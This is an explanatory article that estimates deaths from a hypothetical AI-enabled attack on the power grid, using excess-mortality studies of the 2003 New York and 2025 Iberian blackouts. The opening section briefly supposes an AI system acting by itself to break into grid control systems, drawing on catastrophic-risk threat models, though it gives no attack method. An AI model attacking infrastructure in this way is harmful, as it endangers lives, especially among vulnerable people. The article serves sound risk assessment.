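# How many people would an AI-enabled attack on the power grid kill? Evidence from measured deaths in long blackouts

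## Excess deaths, blackouts and AI threat models

In an AI-enabled attack on the power grid, people using artificial intelligence, or an AI system acting by itself, break into the computers that run an electricity supply and cut the power. Assessments of the dangers of advanced AI often list such an attack as a possible cause of mass death. No cyberattack has yet caused a blackout that was both long and widespread, so past attacks cannot show how many people a successful attack on a large population would kill. Storms, equipment failures and wars have caused such blackouts, and researchers have estimated the number of deaths for several of them. Those estimates are the best evidence available, but they need careful interpretation.

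### Deaths in AI risk papers

Claims about AI harm usually take the form of a threat model, which is a stated chain from an actor and a capability, through an attack, to a harm of a given size. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) described such a chain in five steps: developers build an AI capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, a first harmful event follows, and that event has further effects. They called these further effects the impact and suggested measuring it in units such as lives lost. One of their worked examples is an attack on critical infrastructure by a small terrorist group with AI help. They gave no number for its impact, but wrote that damage to healthcare, energy or communications could lead to "enormous loss of life". They meant the example to illustrate a framework and disclaimed any view on how likely or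 important the threat was.

A year earlier, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) described the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, which left over 200,000 people without power for several hours. It described AI-enhanced attacks as potentially worse and "potentially deadly for the billions of people" who rely on critical infrastructure, but gave no figure for how many of those people would die.

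Later writers also gave no death figures, even when they criticised others for being vague. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, criticised AI safety researchers for describing loss of control in vague terms. They attributed states' threats against infrastructure to the "potential for mass civilian deaths" but did not estimate how many; the harm they quantified was financial, more than $14 billion from two computer worms in 2017. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, similarly criticised missing causal pathways but described the consequences of the cyberattack pathway only in words. In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, discussed dependence on infrastructure without a death figure, but they named what one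 would depend on: which functions fail, for how long, and what alternatives people have.

Writing for policymakers is no more definite about deaths. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a scene in 2030 in which mass outages hit the United States and hospital ventilators are about to shut off, but it gives no death toll for the scene. In 2015, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge published a scenario in which hackers cut power to 93 million Americans. Insurance Journal described the effect on deaths as "a rise in mortality rates".

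An older report from the US National Academy of Sciences, on terrorist attacks against the grid, was more specific. Its estimate, as Security Magazine reported, was that a long blackout during extreme heat or cold could cause "hundreds or even thousands of deaths". That range is loose and depends on the weather, but unlike "enormous", it can be compared with deaths in real blackouts.

When recent work does give numbers, they are often sums of money. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, Matthew van der Merwe's July 2026 study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), starts from an attack that costs $100 billion. Severity scales, which rank harms by level, often allow harm to be measured in money too, so a cyberattack can rank as a catastrophe without killing anyone. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views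 of 272 experts, one commenter argues that cyberattacks involving AI already far exceed the catastrophic level, because that level starts at $20 billion of damage a year.

### Counting excess deaths

Epidemiologists estimate a disaster's death toll through excess deaths, which are the deaths observed in a period minus the deaths expected without the disaster. The expected number, called the baseline, always comes from a model because nobody can observe the same period without the disaster.

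Take an invented region that expects 1,000 deaths in a certain week. The power fails, and registrars record 1,080 deaths.

1,080 observed − 1,000 expected = 80 excess deaths

The method needs only a total and a baseline. It does not identify the 80 people, and its result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the figure of 1,000 is the average for the same week over the previous five years. If the population has been ageing, deaths have probably been rising slowly, and an analyst who extends that trend might expect 1,040, which gives an excess of 40. Another analyst might notice unusually few deaths in the weeks just before the blackout and expect 960, which gives an excess of 120. All three estimates use the same 1,080 death records, but moving the baseline 4% either way from 1,000 is enough to produce a range of 40 to 120 excess deaths.

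Chance adds to the spread. If deaths occur independently at a steady average rate, a weekly count that averages 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 32 (the square root of 1,000) and will land between roughly 938 and 1,062 in 95% of weeks. Even with a perfect baseline, the estimate of 80 excess deaths has a 95% interval of about 18 to 142. A 95% interval (called a confidence interval or a credible interval, depending on the statistical method) is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data and the model. Real intervals are usually wider than this one, because influenza and weather make deaths cluster and because the baseline is uncertain too. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no excess deaths but also with the other values in the range, so the result doesn't prove that the blackout was harmless.

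The length of the period matters for the same reason. If all 80 extra deaths fall on one day, when about 143 people in the region would normally die, the increase is far larger than the usual variation of about 23 either way. Over a month, about 4,300 people would normally die, and chance alone can move that total by nearly 130, so the same 80 deaths would be within the usual variation. Monthly statistics may therefore not show the deaths from a short blackout with a modest toll.

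An official count is the number of deaths that authorities attribute one by one to an event, usually from death certificates. It tends to be lower than the number of excess deaths. For example, a man with lung disease might die in hospital four days after a blackout stops his home oxygen machine. His certificate will probably give lung disease as the cause, and the doctor who signs it may not know that he lost power. This is an indirect death, meaning one caused by heat, cold, or disrupted care, water or services, rather than by the physical force of the event. A hurricane kills some people by force, and coroners can recognise those deaths fairly easily. Loss of power involves hardly any physical force, so almost all the deaths it causes are indirect, the kind most often missed in counts based on death certificates.

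Official counts still have the advantage that someone has looked at each case. Excess deaths are a net figure, so if a blackout keeps people off the roads and prevents five road deaths, the excess will be five lower than the number of deaths the blackout caused.

Excess deaths also include deaths from anything else unusual that happened that week, such as a storm, a cold spell or an epidemic. Mixing those effects with the outage's is called confounding. Suppose the invented region lost power during a hard freeze, which would have killed some people even if their heating had worked. If a neighbouring region with the same baseline went through the same freeze with its power on and recorded 1,050 deaths, then the cold accounts for about 50 of the 80 excess deaths and the outage for about 30. This estimate is only as good as the match between the regions, and the neighbour may have a younger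 population or better-insulated houses. An analyst also cannot subtract every death that looks like a death from cold, because an outage kills some people by cutting off their heating.

The last complication is timing. In mortality displacement, an event brings forward the deaths of very frail people by days or weeks, and fewer deaths than expected follow. Suppose that the region, still expecting 1,000 a week, records 970 deaths in the week after the blackout and 980 in the week after that. Over the three weeks the excess is

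80 − 30 − 20 = 30 deaths.

On this reading, 50 of the people who died in the blackout would have died within two weeks anyway. Whether to include them in the toll depends on its purpose. A coroner would count them, while someone adding up years of life lost would give them very little weight. If a study ends after the first week, researchers cannot separate these deaths from the others. Longer follow-up helps and also captures later deaths from missed treatment, but each added week brings more chance variation and more room for confounding.

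### Person-days without power

To compare blackouts of different sizes, one needs a common unit. A person-day without power is one person lacking electricity for one day, so the total for a blackout is the number of people affected multiplied by the average duration in days:

2,000,000 people × 1.5 days = 3,000,000 person-days

If 30 people died in that blackout, the rate would be 10 deaths per million person-days. Multiplying such a rate by the person-days in an imagined attack replaces "enormous loss of life" with a numerical estimate that people can dispute.

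The unit gives ten million people without power for one day the same weight as one million without power for ten days. These outages would probably not kill the same number of people, since on the first day most homes have food and most hospital generators have fuel. An average duration can also obscure the difference between a majority who get power back within hours and a minority who wait for weeks.

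If "several hours" in Ukraine in 2015 meant six, the attack caused about 50,000 person-days without power. Van der Merwe estimates that causing $100 billion of damage would take a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week, or 700 million person-days. That is 14,000 times as much. GovAI similarly puts the scenario four orders of magnitude beyond any grid cyberattack on record.

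### Why evidence from storms and accidents has to do

The Ukrainian outage was the first that security researchers considered proven to have been caused by a cyberattack (Fortune, 2016). Few attacks have followed it. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) reviewed 873 cyber incidents from 2005 to 2023 logged by the Council on Foreign Relations and found eight in which attackers destroyed data or carried out sabotage at energy facilities. He judged that the best known of the attacks on energy caused no lasting disruption.

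New cases appeared in 2026, but none was a long, widespread blackout attributable to hacking. In August, British newspapers reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a power plant, the first such case in the country according to CBS News' *Iran-linked hackers blamed for taking down U.K. power plant for first time* (2026). The plant was a small-scale generator and stayed off for four days, according to Power Technology's *Iran-backed hackers shut down UK power plant for four days* (2026). A grid can normally cover the loss of one small generator from other plants, so the shutdown did not necessarily leave any customers without power.

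The Caracas blackout was more serious, but its cause is less clear. US officials told The New York Times that cyber intrusions had cut power in the city in January, before the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro’s capture substantiated*, which relays that reporting, the hackers restored supply within minutes, yet some neighbourhoods near the raid had no power for up to three days. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm in conflicts, also lists an alleged US strike that physically damaged several substations in Caracas on 3 January, so nobody can attribute the longer outages to hacking alone.

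In December 2026, Kyiv residents were living with prolonged outages caused by Russian strikes on the energy system. *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the hackers, meanwhile, had defaced the electricity company's website. Europe's largest blackout since 2003, in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, happened without an attacker. Initial investigations, summarised by the International Energy Agency (IEA), found a combination of technical causes, including unstable voltage.

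So anyone who wants to know what a cyber blackout would do has to look at blackouts with other causes. Johansmeyer did this to find out whether a cyber blackout would set off riots. The approach seems at least as sound for estimating deaths, because a power cut stops a home oxygen machine whatever caused it.

Deaths after hurricanes are an imperfect guide to deaths from a cyberattack, and could be too high or too low. A hurricane also floods roads and wrecks houses, so its total death toll overstates the deaths from losing power alone. Johansmeyer stresses that damage from cyberattacks is often reversible, which suggests shorter outages than after a hurricane. But an attacker can choose when to strike, and in the CSIS scenario the phones and banks fail along with the electricity, which may not happen in an ordinary blackout. Johansmeyer considers a cyberattack that cuts power to tens of millions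 of people highly improbable. He may well be right, but how many people would die in such an attack is a separate question.

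## New York, August 2003: one day without power in summer

On Thursday 14 August 2003, a failure that began on transmission lines in Ohio spread across the northeastern United States and into Ontario, cutting power to about 55 million people. Neither a storm nor an attack caused the blackout. A software fault had silenced the alarms in an Ohio utility's control room, so operators there did not know they needed to redistribute the load. Unlike people hit by a hurricane, those affected lost only electricity and the services that run on it.

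The power failed in New York City at about 4:10 p.m., on a day with temperatures in the 90s Fahrenheit (above 32°C). Power returned to some neighbourhoods by early the next morning and to the whole city that evening, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. Baruch College's *Blackout of 2003* puts full restoration at 9:30 p.m. on Friday, about 29 hours after the start. Fox News' *Spike in deaths blamed on 2003 NYC power outage* reports that the weather was very warm but did not qualify as a heat wave, and that a few pockets of the city may have waited longer than Friday evening for power.

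*Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* reports that the blackout covered the entire city, home to over eight million people. Many residents got power back well before the 29 hours were up, so one day is a reasonable round figure for the average outage, though perhaps a little high.

### From six deaths to ninety

The city's health department attributed six deaths to the blackout, most of them from carbon monoxide poisoning. *Lights Out: Impact of the August 2003 Power Outage* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated that the blackout caused about 90 deaths.

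They could have compared the two blackout days with the same dates in other years, but those dates fell on different weekdays, in different weather, and in years with a different underlying death rate. Instead they modelled the number of deaths in the city on every day from 1987 to 2005, about 6,900 days in all. They used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of events, which epidemiologists also use to study deaths from heat and air pollution. In simplified form the model is

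log(expected deaths on a day) = constant + weekday + weather + season + long-term trend + β × blackout

All the terms before the last one make up the baseline. The model uses thousands of ordinary days to estimate how deaths vary by day of the week and time of year. "Blackout" equals 1 on 14 and 15 August 2003 and 0 on every other day, so β measures the difference between the baseline and deaths on those two days. Because the model uses the logarithm of deaths, e^β is the ratio of deaths to the number expected. A β of 0.225 means about 25% more deaths than expected, since e^0.225 ≈ 1.25.

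Because deaths cluster, Anderson and Bell also allowed for more variation than a plain Poisson model assumes (overdispersion), which widens the intervals to better reflect the uncertainty.

The study estimated accidental and non-accidental deaths separately. Fox News reported how many of the 90 excess deaths were in each group. Dividing each group's excess deaths by its percentage increase gives the number of deaths expected in that group over the two days, which can be used to convert the intervals from percentages into deaths.

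| Cause of death | Increase (95% interval) | Expected deaths, two days | Excess deaths (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | 122% (28–287%) | about 10 | 12 (3–28) |
| Non-accidental | 25% (12–41%) | about 310 | 78 (36–125) |
| All | 28% | about 320 | 90 (roughly 45–135) |

The interval in the bottom row is approximate and assumes that the errors in the two rows above it are independent.

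Accidental deaths more than doubled, but this added only a dozen deaths because few people die in accidents on a normal day. Deaths from illness rose by a much smaller percentage but added 78: 38 from cardiovascular conditions, 3 from respiratory problems and 37 from other conditions. The official count of six lies within the interval for accidental deaths, so the health department may have missed few of them. Nearly all of the gap between 6 and 90 is deaths from illness, the indirect deaths that official counts tend to miss.

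*Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, a review that covers the New York findings, reports that people aged 65 to 74 were the most vulnerable, rather than the very old. One explanation it relays is that vulnerable people had to exert themselves more when the lifts and subways stopped. That would fit the age pattern, since a 68-year-old is more likely than a 90-year-old to try climbing fifteen floors.

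The 28% figure is for whole calendar days, so it includes the first 16 hours of 14 August, when the power was still on. Including those hours makes the effect look smaller. If all 90 excess deaths happened during the 29 hours of the outage, deaths in those hours were about 45% above normal.

### Would these people have died soon anyway?

If the blackout had only hastened deaths by a few days, the number of deaths would have dipped soon afterward. Anderson and Bell looked for this dip in the rest of August 2003, but found that the risk of death stayed slightly above normal. They concluded that mortality displacement of a few days did not explain the spike.

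This is good evidence against a sharp rebound. New York expected about 480 deaths over any three days that month, so a shortfall of 90 between Saturday and Monday would have been obvious. A slower rebound is harder to rule out. The city expected about 2,550 deaths over the remaining 16 days of August. Chance alone can move that total by 100 either way, so a shortfall of 20 or 30 could easily go unnoticed. If the blackout killed people who would otherwise have died around Christmas, the August figures would not show it.

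The slight elevation may mean that the blackout kept causing deaths after the power returned, for instance through missed treatment, in which case 90 is too low. Or the model's baseline may have been a little low for that August, in which case 90 is slightly too high. With 320 expected deaths, each 1% error in the baseline changes the excess by about three.

### The limits of two days in one city

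The rise in deaths was real. A two-day count of about 320 deaths has a standard deviation of about 18 from chance alone, and the excess of 90 is five times that. The health department's analysis shows the same spike, with deaths on the surrounding days mostly within the predicted range. The size of the rise is much less certain, since the data are compatible with anywhere from 45 to 135 excess deaths.

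More years of ordinary days would hardly narrow that range, because the existing 19 years already give a good baseline, while β depends on only two days. Even with a perfect baseline, random variation in the roughly 390 non-accidental deaths on those two days would produce an interval of about 13% to 38%, nearly as wide as the one Anderson and Bell reported. Only data from more blackouts could make the estimate much more precise. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, also criticise the indicator method for its low statistical power and for treating an association as causal.

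That second criticism matters because the indicator includes the effect of everything unusual about the two days, even things that wouldn't recur in another blackout. The model adjusts for the ordinary effect of a hot Thursday in August, but it cannot remove the effect of fear in a city that had been attacked on 11 September less than two years earlier. Shao Lin, an epidemiologist at the New York State Department of Health, told Reuters Health that people stuck in dark subway trains did not know what had happened, and that such stress can trigger a heart attack. People might be even more frightened if they knew that an attack had caused the blackout.

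Air pollution is another complication. Fox News reports that the city's monitors did not work during the outage and that some pollutants rose shortly afterwards. Elsewhere in the blackout region, the air became much cleaner after fossil-fuelled power stations in the Ohio Valley shut down. Physics Today's *The massive Northeast blackout* (2004) reports that University of Maryland scientists sampled the air from a light aircraft about 24 hours into the blackout and found 90% less sulphur dioxide than normal, 50% less ozone and 70% fewer light-scattering particles. The blackout caused the cleaner air, so this is not strictly confounding. But if the cleaner air reached New York and saved some lives there, a similar blackout in a region with little pollution from power stations would not bring the same benefit.

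The temptation to apply the New York result elsewhere is strong, and US government analysts have reused it too. In Simply Statistics' *The power of power* (2012), a post on a biostatistics blog, the writer applied it to Baltimore during a blackout that summer. The city normally had about 17 deaths a day in summer, so three days with the New York increase would mean

17 × 3 × 0.28 ≈ 14 excess deaths.

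The writer rightly called the assumption behind this figure "a BIG if". Only a little over half of the electricity company's customers in Baltimore had lost power, which suggests a lower figure. But the city was in a heat wave, and the third day without power may well be more dangerous than the first.

The effects of a blackout also depend on the time of day and the season. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, a study of Tokyo, notes that the 2003 blackout began while people were out, and that New York's emergency crews carried out 800 lift rescues. A power cut at three in the morning would trap far fewer people in lifts and trains, and one in winter would expose people to cold instead of heat. The study also describes the blackout as an evening event in moderate temperatures, which is hard to reconcile with a start at 4:10 p.m. on a day when temperatures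 were in the 90s.

### Ambulance calls and hospital admissions

Ambulance and hospital records provide a check on the mortality model. Emergency medical calls rose by 58%, to more than 5,000 a day, according to *Effects of the August 2003 blackout on the New York City healthcare delivery system* (2005). At Montefiore Medical Center, one of the city's largest hospitals, 65 people came to the emergency department because a ventilator, oxygen compressor or other breathing device had failed, and the hospital admitted 37 of them. It had no such cases in the comparison periods before and after the blackout, so the link with the power cut is clear without a regression.

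In a 2011 study, Lin and her colleagues compared deaths and hospital admissions across the city on the two blackout days with those on summer days of moderate temperature, and separately with those on days as hot as the blackout days. Deaths and respiratory admissions rose significantly during the blackout, and the effects were stronger than on the comparably hot days, so heat alone does not explain the harm. The increases were most striking among elderly people, women and patients with chronic bronchitis.

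Lin's team also found that better-off people were more likely to go into hospital during the blackout, the reverse of the pattern on hot days. Perhaps better-off people normally rely on air conditioning to protect them from heat, and they lost it when the power failed.

They described the significant increases as two- to eightfold. That range must refer to narrower categories than deaths from all causes, since a doubling of all deaths would have meant about 320 extra deaths in two days instead of 90. A doubling fits Anderson and Bell's estimate for accidental deaths.

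Lin and her colleagues found no significant rise in cardiovascular admissions, yet cardiovascular conditions account for 38 of the 90 excess deaths. Admissions for breathing problems surged, but these problems account for only three excess deaths. Possibly people whose oxygen machines stopped had time to reach a hospital, while many people with heart attacks did not, especially as ambulances were slower than usual. The numbers are small, and chance may account for part of the contrast. Even so, hospital admissions would have been a poor guide to which patients were dying.

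### Smaller outages in the same city

New York has had many smaller power cuts, which partly make up for having only one event to study. In *Health Impacts of Citywide and Localized Power Outages in New York City*, Dominianni, Lane and colleagues (2017) used records of outages from 2002 to 2014 in the 66 networks that make up the city's grid. They matched deaths and hospital admissions to the network where they occurred, then ran a Poisson regression that adjusted for temperature and trends over time and allowed for effects some days after an outage. They then pooled the results by season.

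After outages in cold weather, deaths rose by 6% (95% interval 1–12%) and cardiovascular admissions by 14% (3–26%). Deaths did not clearly rise after outages in warm weather, but admissions for kidney disease rose by 16% (0–34%). Konstantinoudis and Riou summarise the effect as a 2 to 6% increase in deaths over the following one to three days, far below the 28% increase in August 2003. They do not mention in that summary that the evidence for a rise is much firmer for winter than for summer.

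Dominianni and colleagues also examined two larger local blackouts, in Northern Manhattan in July 1999 and Western Queens in July 2006. Each affected roughly 200,000 people during a heat wave. The estimated increases in mortality were similar to or greater than the 2003 increase but not statistically significant, as expected with so few deaths. At the citywide rate, 200,000 New Yorkers would have about four deaths a day, so a 28% increase would be about one extra death a day, too few to distinguish reliably from chance.

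A local outage is likely to kill a smaller proportion of the people it affects than a citywide one, because someone in a dark building can stay with a relative a few streets away, and the ambulances, pharmacies and subway lines in the rest of the city still work. In 2003 the whole city lost power, as it would in a widespread cyberattack.

The percentages may also be small because researchers count a whole county as exposed even when only a small share of its customers lose power. *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations*, a study of Americans on Medicare (the federal health insurance that mainly covers people over 65), examined outages of eight hours or more in 2018. In its main analysis, emergency respiratory admissions were 2.5% higher on the day of an outage. The increase was 5.2% when at least 3% of a county's electricity customers lost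 power, and 6.7% when at least 5% did. Storms cause many outages and may be responsible for some of this increase. But even at the 5% threshold, up to 95% of a county's customers could still have had power, and their normal admissions would dilute any increase among those who lost it.

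## Spain and Portugal, April 2025: ten hours without power in mild weather

At 12:33 p.m. on Monday 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds. About 55 million people live in the regions that lost power, nearly seven times the population of New York City in 2003. Experts from Europe's grid operators later confirmed the early finding that the causes were technical, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. The Spanish government reached the same conclusion, according to La Nación's *España afirma que apagón se debió a factores técnicos, no a ciberataque*.

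The blackout was close to a clean test of what losing electricity does to a large population, because the usual sources of confounding were almost absent. There was no storm, and the European experts called the day of the blackout "a typical spring day", according to ECO News' *The Iberian blackout was the worst in Europe*. Instituto de Salud Carlos III's *MoMo. Monitorización de la mortalidad diaria por todas las causas* (2025) estimates that heat and cold caused 12 deaths in Spain in the whole of April 2025, compared with 1,331 in January. Konstantinoudis and Riou report that influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus were all at ordinary levels for the time of year.

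Ten hours is a reasonable estimate of the typical outage in both countries. In Spain, some areas in the north and in Andalusia had power again by about 5 p.m., and operators had restored 55% of the national supply by 10:55 p.m., according to *Blackout in Spain*, an analysis of the emergency medical services. In Portugal, the grid operator, REN, calculated an average interruption of 605.6 minutes, or about ten hours, in its service quality report for 2025, *Relatório da Qualidade de Serviço*. Ten hours for 55 million people is about 23 million person-days without power.

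Authorities and the press linked very few deaths to the blackout. Konstantinoudis and Riou count eight, seven in Spain and one in Portugal, and attribute four of them to fires or carbon monoxide. A separate count in the Spanish media reached ten. The person who died in Portugal was a 77-year-old woman on a ventilator at home. RTP Madeira reported that her family blamed the power cut and that the health minister ordered an audit.

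### Two days of high mortality in Spain

The first estimate of excess deaths came from MoMo, the daily death-monitoring system that Spain set up in 2004 after the previous summer's heatwave. It collects death records electronically from 4,128 civil registries covering 94% of the population and compares them with a modelled baseline. The blackout interrupted the system for a few days, but the registries later sent the missing records.

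García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, found nothing unusual on 28 April, when Spain had 20 fewer deaths than expected. They estimated 84 excess deaths on 29 April (95% interval 23 to 145) and 83 on 30 April (22 to 144), each 7.2% above the baseline. Over the three days, the excess was 147 deaths, or 4.2%, with an interval of −35 to 330.

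The three-day total is compatible with zero even though deaths were clearly raised on two of the days. This is partly because the first day had 20 fewer deaths than expected, but mostly because of how the interval was calculated. The three-day interval is three times as wide as the daily ones, as if the daily limits had simply been added together. That would be correct if the model made the same error every day, for instance because its baseline was too low all week. But chance variation partly cancels from one day to the next, and if the errors on the three days were independent, the interval would be about 42 to 252 extra deaths. The correct width is probably somewhere between these two cases, so the evidence for extra deaths is stronger than the published interval suggests.

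García-García and colleagues also ran a check that does not rely on a formula. They calculated the three-day excess in deaths starting on each day from 15 April to 11 May in six different years. The blackout ranked twelfth among these 162 periods, so an excess at least that large occurred about 7% of the time. They concluded that the blackout might have caused the rise, or that it might be random. They also noted that the rise was uneven across the provinces, whereas a nationwide cause might have produced a more uniform increase.

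Even the ranking depends on the baseline. In 2023, Spain had 15,891 fewer deaths than MoMo's baseline, a gap of 3.5% or about 44 a day. A three-day period that year was therefore about 130 deaths below the baseline on average, and was unlikely to exceed the blackout's excess of 147. With that gap removed, an excess that large may occur in more than 7% of three-day periods. The gap was much smaller in April 2025. Outside the blackout period, deaths that month ran about eight a day above the baseline, and correcting for that would lower the three-day excess from 147 to roughly 125.

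### Predicting the week without the blackout

Konstantinoudis and Riou published a more elaborate analysis of both countries in Nature Communications in July 2026. They used daily deaths in 22 mainland regions from 2010 onwards, split by sex and into three age groups. They trained a model on the period before the blackout, used it to predict how many people would have died over a week if the power had stayed on, and subtracted that prediction from the actual number of deaths.

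For each country, sex and age group, the model has the form

log(expected death rate) = constant + public holiday + temperature + region + weekday + week of the year + trend

The temperature term includes the preceding 21 days, because cold can kill people weeks later. The trend is the hardest part to specify, because death rates had moved erratically since 2020. Konstantinoudis and Riou tried three versions. The simplest lets each week deviate from the average at random, independently of the other weeks. The second adds a straight line, so that death rates can rise or fall steadily over the years. The third is a second-order random walk, a flexible curve that continues in its recent direction unless the data show a change.

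To choose among the models, they tested each one on weeks for which they already knew the number of deaths. They trained each model on data from 2010 to 2024 and predicted the first week of 2025. Then they added that week to the training data, predicted the second week, and so on until 27 April, the day before the blackout. They scored the predictions on whether they were too high or too low on average (bias), the typical size of the errors, and how often the real number fell inside the model's 95% interval (coverage). Coverage matters most because a model with overly narrow intervals would make ordinary weeks appear to have "significant" excess deaths.

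The winning model then predicted daily deaths for the week of the blackout. Because it is Bayesian, it produces a distribution of plausible counts for each day instead of a single number. Subtracting these counts from the observed count gives a distribution of excess deaths, and the estimates are its median and a 95% interval.

| | Day of the blackout | First three days | Whole week |
|---|---|---|---|
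| Spain | +14 (−59 to 80) | +167 (28 to 300) | +72 (−202 to 319) |
| Portugal | −32 (−71 to 4) | +6 (−65 to 73) | −19 (−154 to 94) |

For Spain, the three-day estimate of 167 excess deaths is close to MoMo's 147. Konstantinoudis and Riou give the relative increase as 2.4%, but this is probably a mistake, because 167 is 2.4% of about 7,000 deaths and Spain would normally have only about 3,500 in three days. The increase should be close to 5%, which is still far below the 28% in New York in 2003.

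The three-day window also avoids uncertainty about the dates of death. The Spanish excess fell almost entirely on 29 and 30 April. People may have died on those days because the blackout had delayed their care, or they may have died on 28 April and been recorded a day late. If someone who lived alone died on the evening of 28 April and a relative found the body the next day, the death could easily be dated 29 April. Konstantinoudis and Riou could not tell which had happened, but the three-day total includes the death either way.

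### Who died

Most of the excess deaths in Spain were among women over 84. Konstantinoudis and Riou estimate 98 excess deaths in this group (21 to 167) and two among men of the same age (−56 to 60). Across all ages, they estimate 139 for women and 27 for men. They suggest disruption to home nursing, outpatient care and care homes as an explanation, and note that women make up most of the oldest age group. But almost equal numbers of men and women die each day in Spain, so the larger number of old women cannot by itself explain the fivefold difference across all ages.

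García-García and colleagues found a similar split by sex, with 125 excess deaths among women and 22 among men, but a different pattern by age. They estimated 94 excess deaths among people aged 65–84 and 32 among those aged 85 and over, while Konstantinoudis and Riou estimated 50 and 99. The two studies use largely the same death records, so most of the disagreement must come from the baselines. Changing the baseline for each age group by 3 or 4% is enough to turn one result into the other.

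The surveillance study's interval for excess deaths in the 65–84 group, 63 to 125, is much too narrow. About 1,360 people in that group would normally die in three days, and chance alone can move such a count by about 72 either way, more than twice the margin in the published interval. A more realistic interval would be about 20 to 165. Women probably accounted for most of the excess, since both analyses agree on this, but neither reliably shows whether these deaths were mostly among women in their seventies or their nineties.

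### The dispute over method

Konstantinoudis and Riou object to the indicator method used in earlier work on New York, on grounds of statistical power and causation. They say that prediction needs no assumption about how exposure relates to deaths, and that researchers can test it on other weeks.

The two methods are more alike than this suggests, because the coefficient β in the New York model also measures the gap between the baseline and recorded deaths. Both are limited by the small number of blackout days. The published margin of error for Spain's three-day excess is about 136 deaths either way, and chance alone would make it about 115 even if the baseline were perfect. The prediction method also can't separate the blackout's effect from that of anything else unusual about 28 to 30 April. With either method, the case for attributing the excess to the blackout depends on the mild weather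 and the absence of an epidemic.

Prediction is easier to test, but an indicator model can use data from the months after the event as well as those before, which helps when the trend is changing. It also suits studies of many outages at once. *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations*, the Medicare study, modelled outage days this way across 2,161 American counties, with a median of two outages per county in the year, so its statistical power did not depend on one event.

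They also object that the MoMo study, which used prediction too, reported no validation, ignored correlation between neighbouring regions, and left the COVID-19 years out of its training data.

Konstantinoudis and Riou are largely right about validation. The comparison with 162 other periods is a kind of test, but it cannot show whether the model's intervals have the right width. Their objection about regions turned out to matter little. If neighbouring regions tend to have high deaths on the same days, treating them as independent makes a national total look more certain than it is. But the main model in Konstantinoudis and Riou's own paper has no spatial structure either, because Portugal has so few regions, and adding one as a check gave identical results.

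Deciding how to treat the pandemic is harder. A model trained on the worst COVID-19 weeks could predict too many deaths, while one that leaves out 2020 to 2024 would have to extrapolate the change in the death rate since 2019. Konstantinoudis and Riou compromised by dropping only the weeks in which either country recorded more than 100 confirmed COVID-19 deaths. This seems sensible, although the cut-off is arbitrary and they report no test of a different one. Their complaint about the MoMo study may rest on a misreading. García-García and colleagues describe leaving out 2020 to 2022 when they chose years to compare with 2025, which is separate from how the MoMo model was trained.

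A better test of causation would be whether more people died where the power stayed off longer. Neither team could run it, because no official record exists of when each area got its power back, and times varied even within a single town. The rough evidence available does not show this pattern. On the day of the blackout, the excess was limited to Galicia and Andalusia, and parts of Andalusia were among the first places to be reconnected. The Canary and Balearic Islands kept their power, but they are too small to provide a useful comparison. Together they would normally have only about 230 deaths in three days, and chance can move that number by 13% either way, which could easily hide an effect of about 5%.

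The excess deaths in Spain are more likely than not real. Two baselines built in different ways give similar totals, the timing fits the blackout, and deaths also rose sharply in the earlier New York blackout. The size of the excess is much less certain, and a true figure of 50 would not be surprising.

### Did the excess disappear within a week?

By the end of the week, the estimate of excess deaths in Spain had fallen from 167 to 72, and its uncertainty interval included zero. This implies about 95 fewer deaths than expected between 1 and 4 May. García-García and colleagues found the same dip, which was large enough for the European monitoring network EuroMOMO to report lower-than-expected mortality in Spain for the week.

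Konstantinoudis and Riou offer two explanations. One is that the blackout brought forward deaths that would have happened soon anyway (mortality displacement), in which case more than half of the 167 people lost less than a week of life. The other is random variation in deaths on the four added days, when the blackout had little or no effect.

The shortfall of 95 deaths could be chance. Spain would normally have about 4,600 deaths in four days, and chance alone can move that total by more than 130 either way. The weekly interval of −202 to 319 doesn't show whether deaths were displaced either, because it includes both 167, the result if none were, and zero, the result if all were.

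Comparing age groups is more informative. If the blackout brought forward the deaths of very frail people, the later dip in deaths should be largest among the oldest, who had the largest rise.

| Age group in Spain | Excess, first three days | Excess, whole week | Implied change, 1–4 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | +18 | −36 | −54 |
| 65–84 | +50 | −26 | −76 |
| Over 84 | +99 | +127 | +28 |

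The age-group figures do not add up exactly to the national total because each is a separate median. Their pattern is the opposite of what displacement predicts. Among people over 84, the excess grew during the rest of the week, and for women in that group it rose from 98 to 124. The dip came entirely from younger people, whose deaths had barely risen. None of the weekly figures is distinguishable from zero, so this pattern does not rule out displacement, but it makes noise the better explanation.

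A seven-day window would not show whether the blackout had brought deaths forward by several weeks. MoMo recorded 801 more deaths than expected from 1 to 28 May, so there was no lasting deficit. This is weak evidence about the blackout's effect, however, because bringing all 167 deaths forward from May would have lowered that month's total by only half a percent, and the baseline was off by more than that. In the Canary Islands, where the power had stayed on, deaths in May were 4.6% above the baseline.

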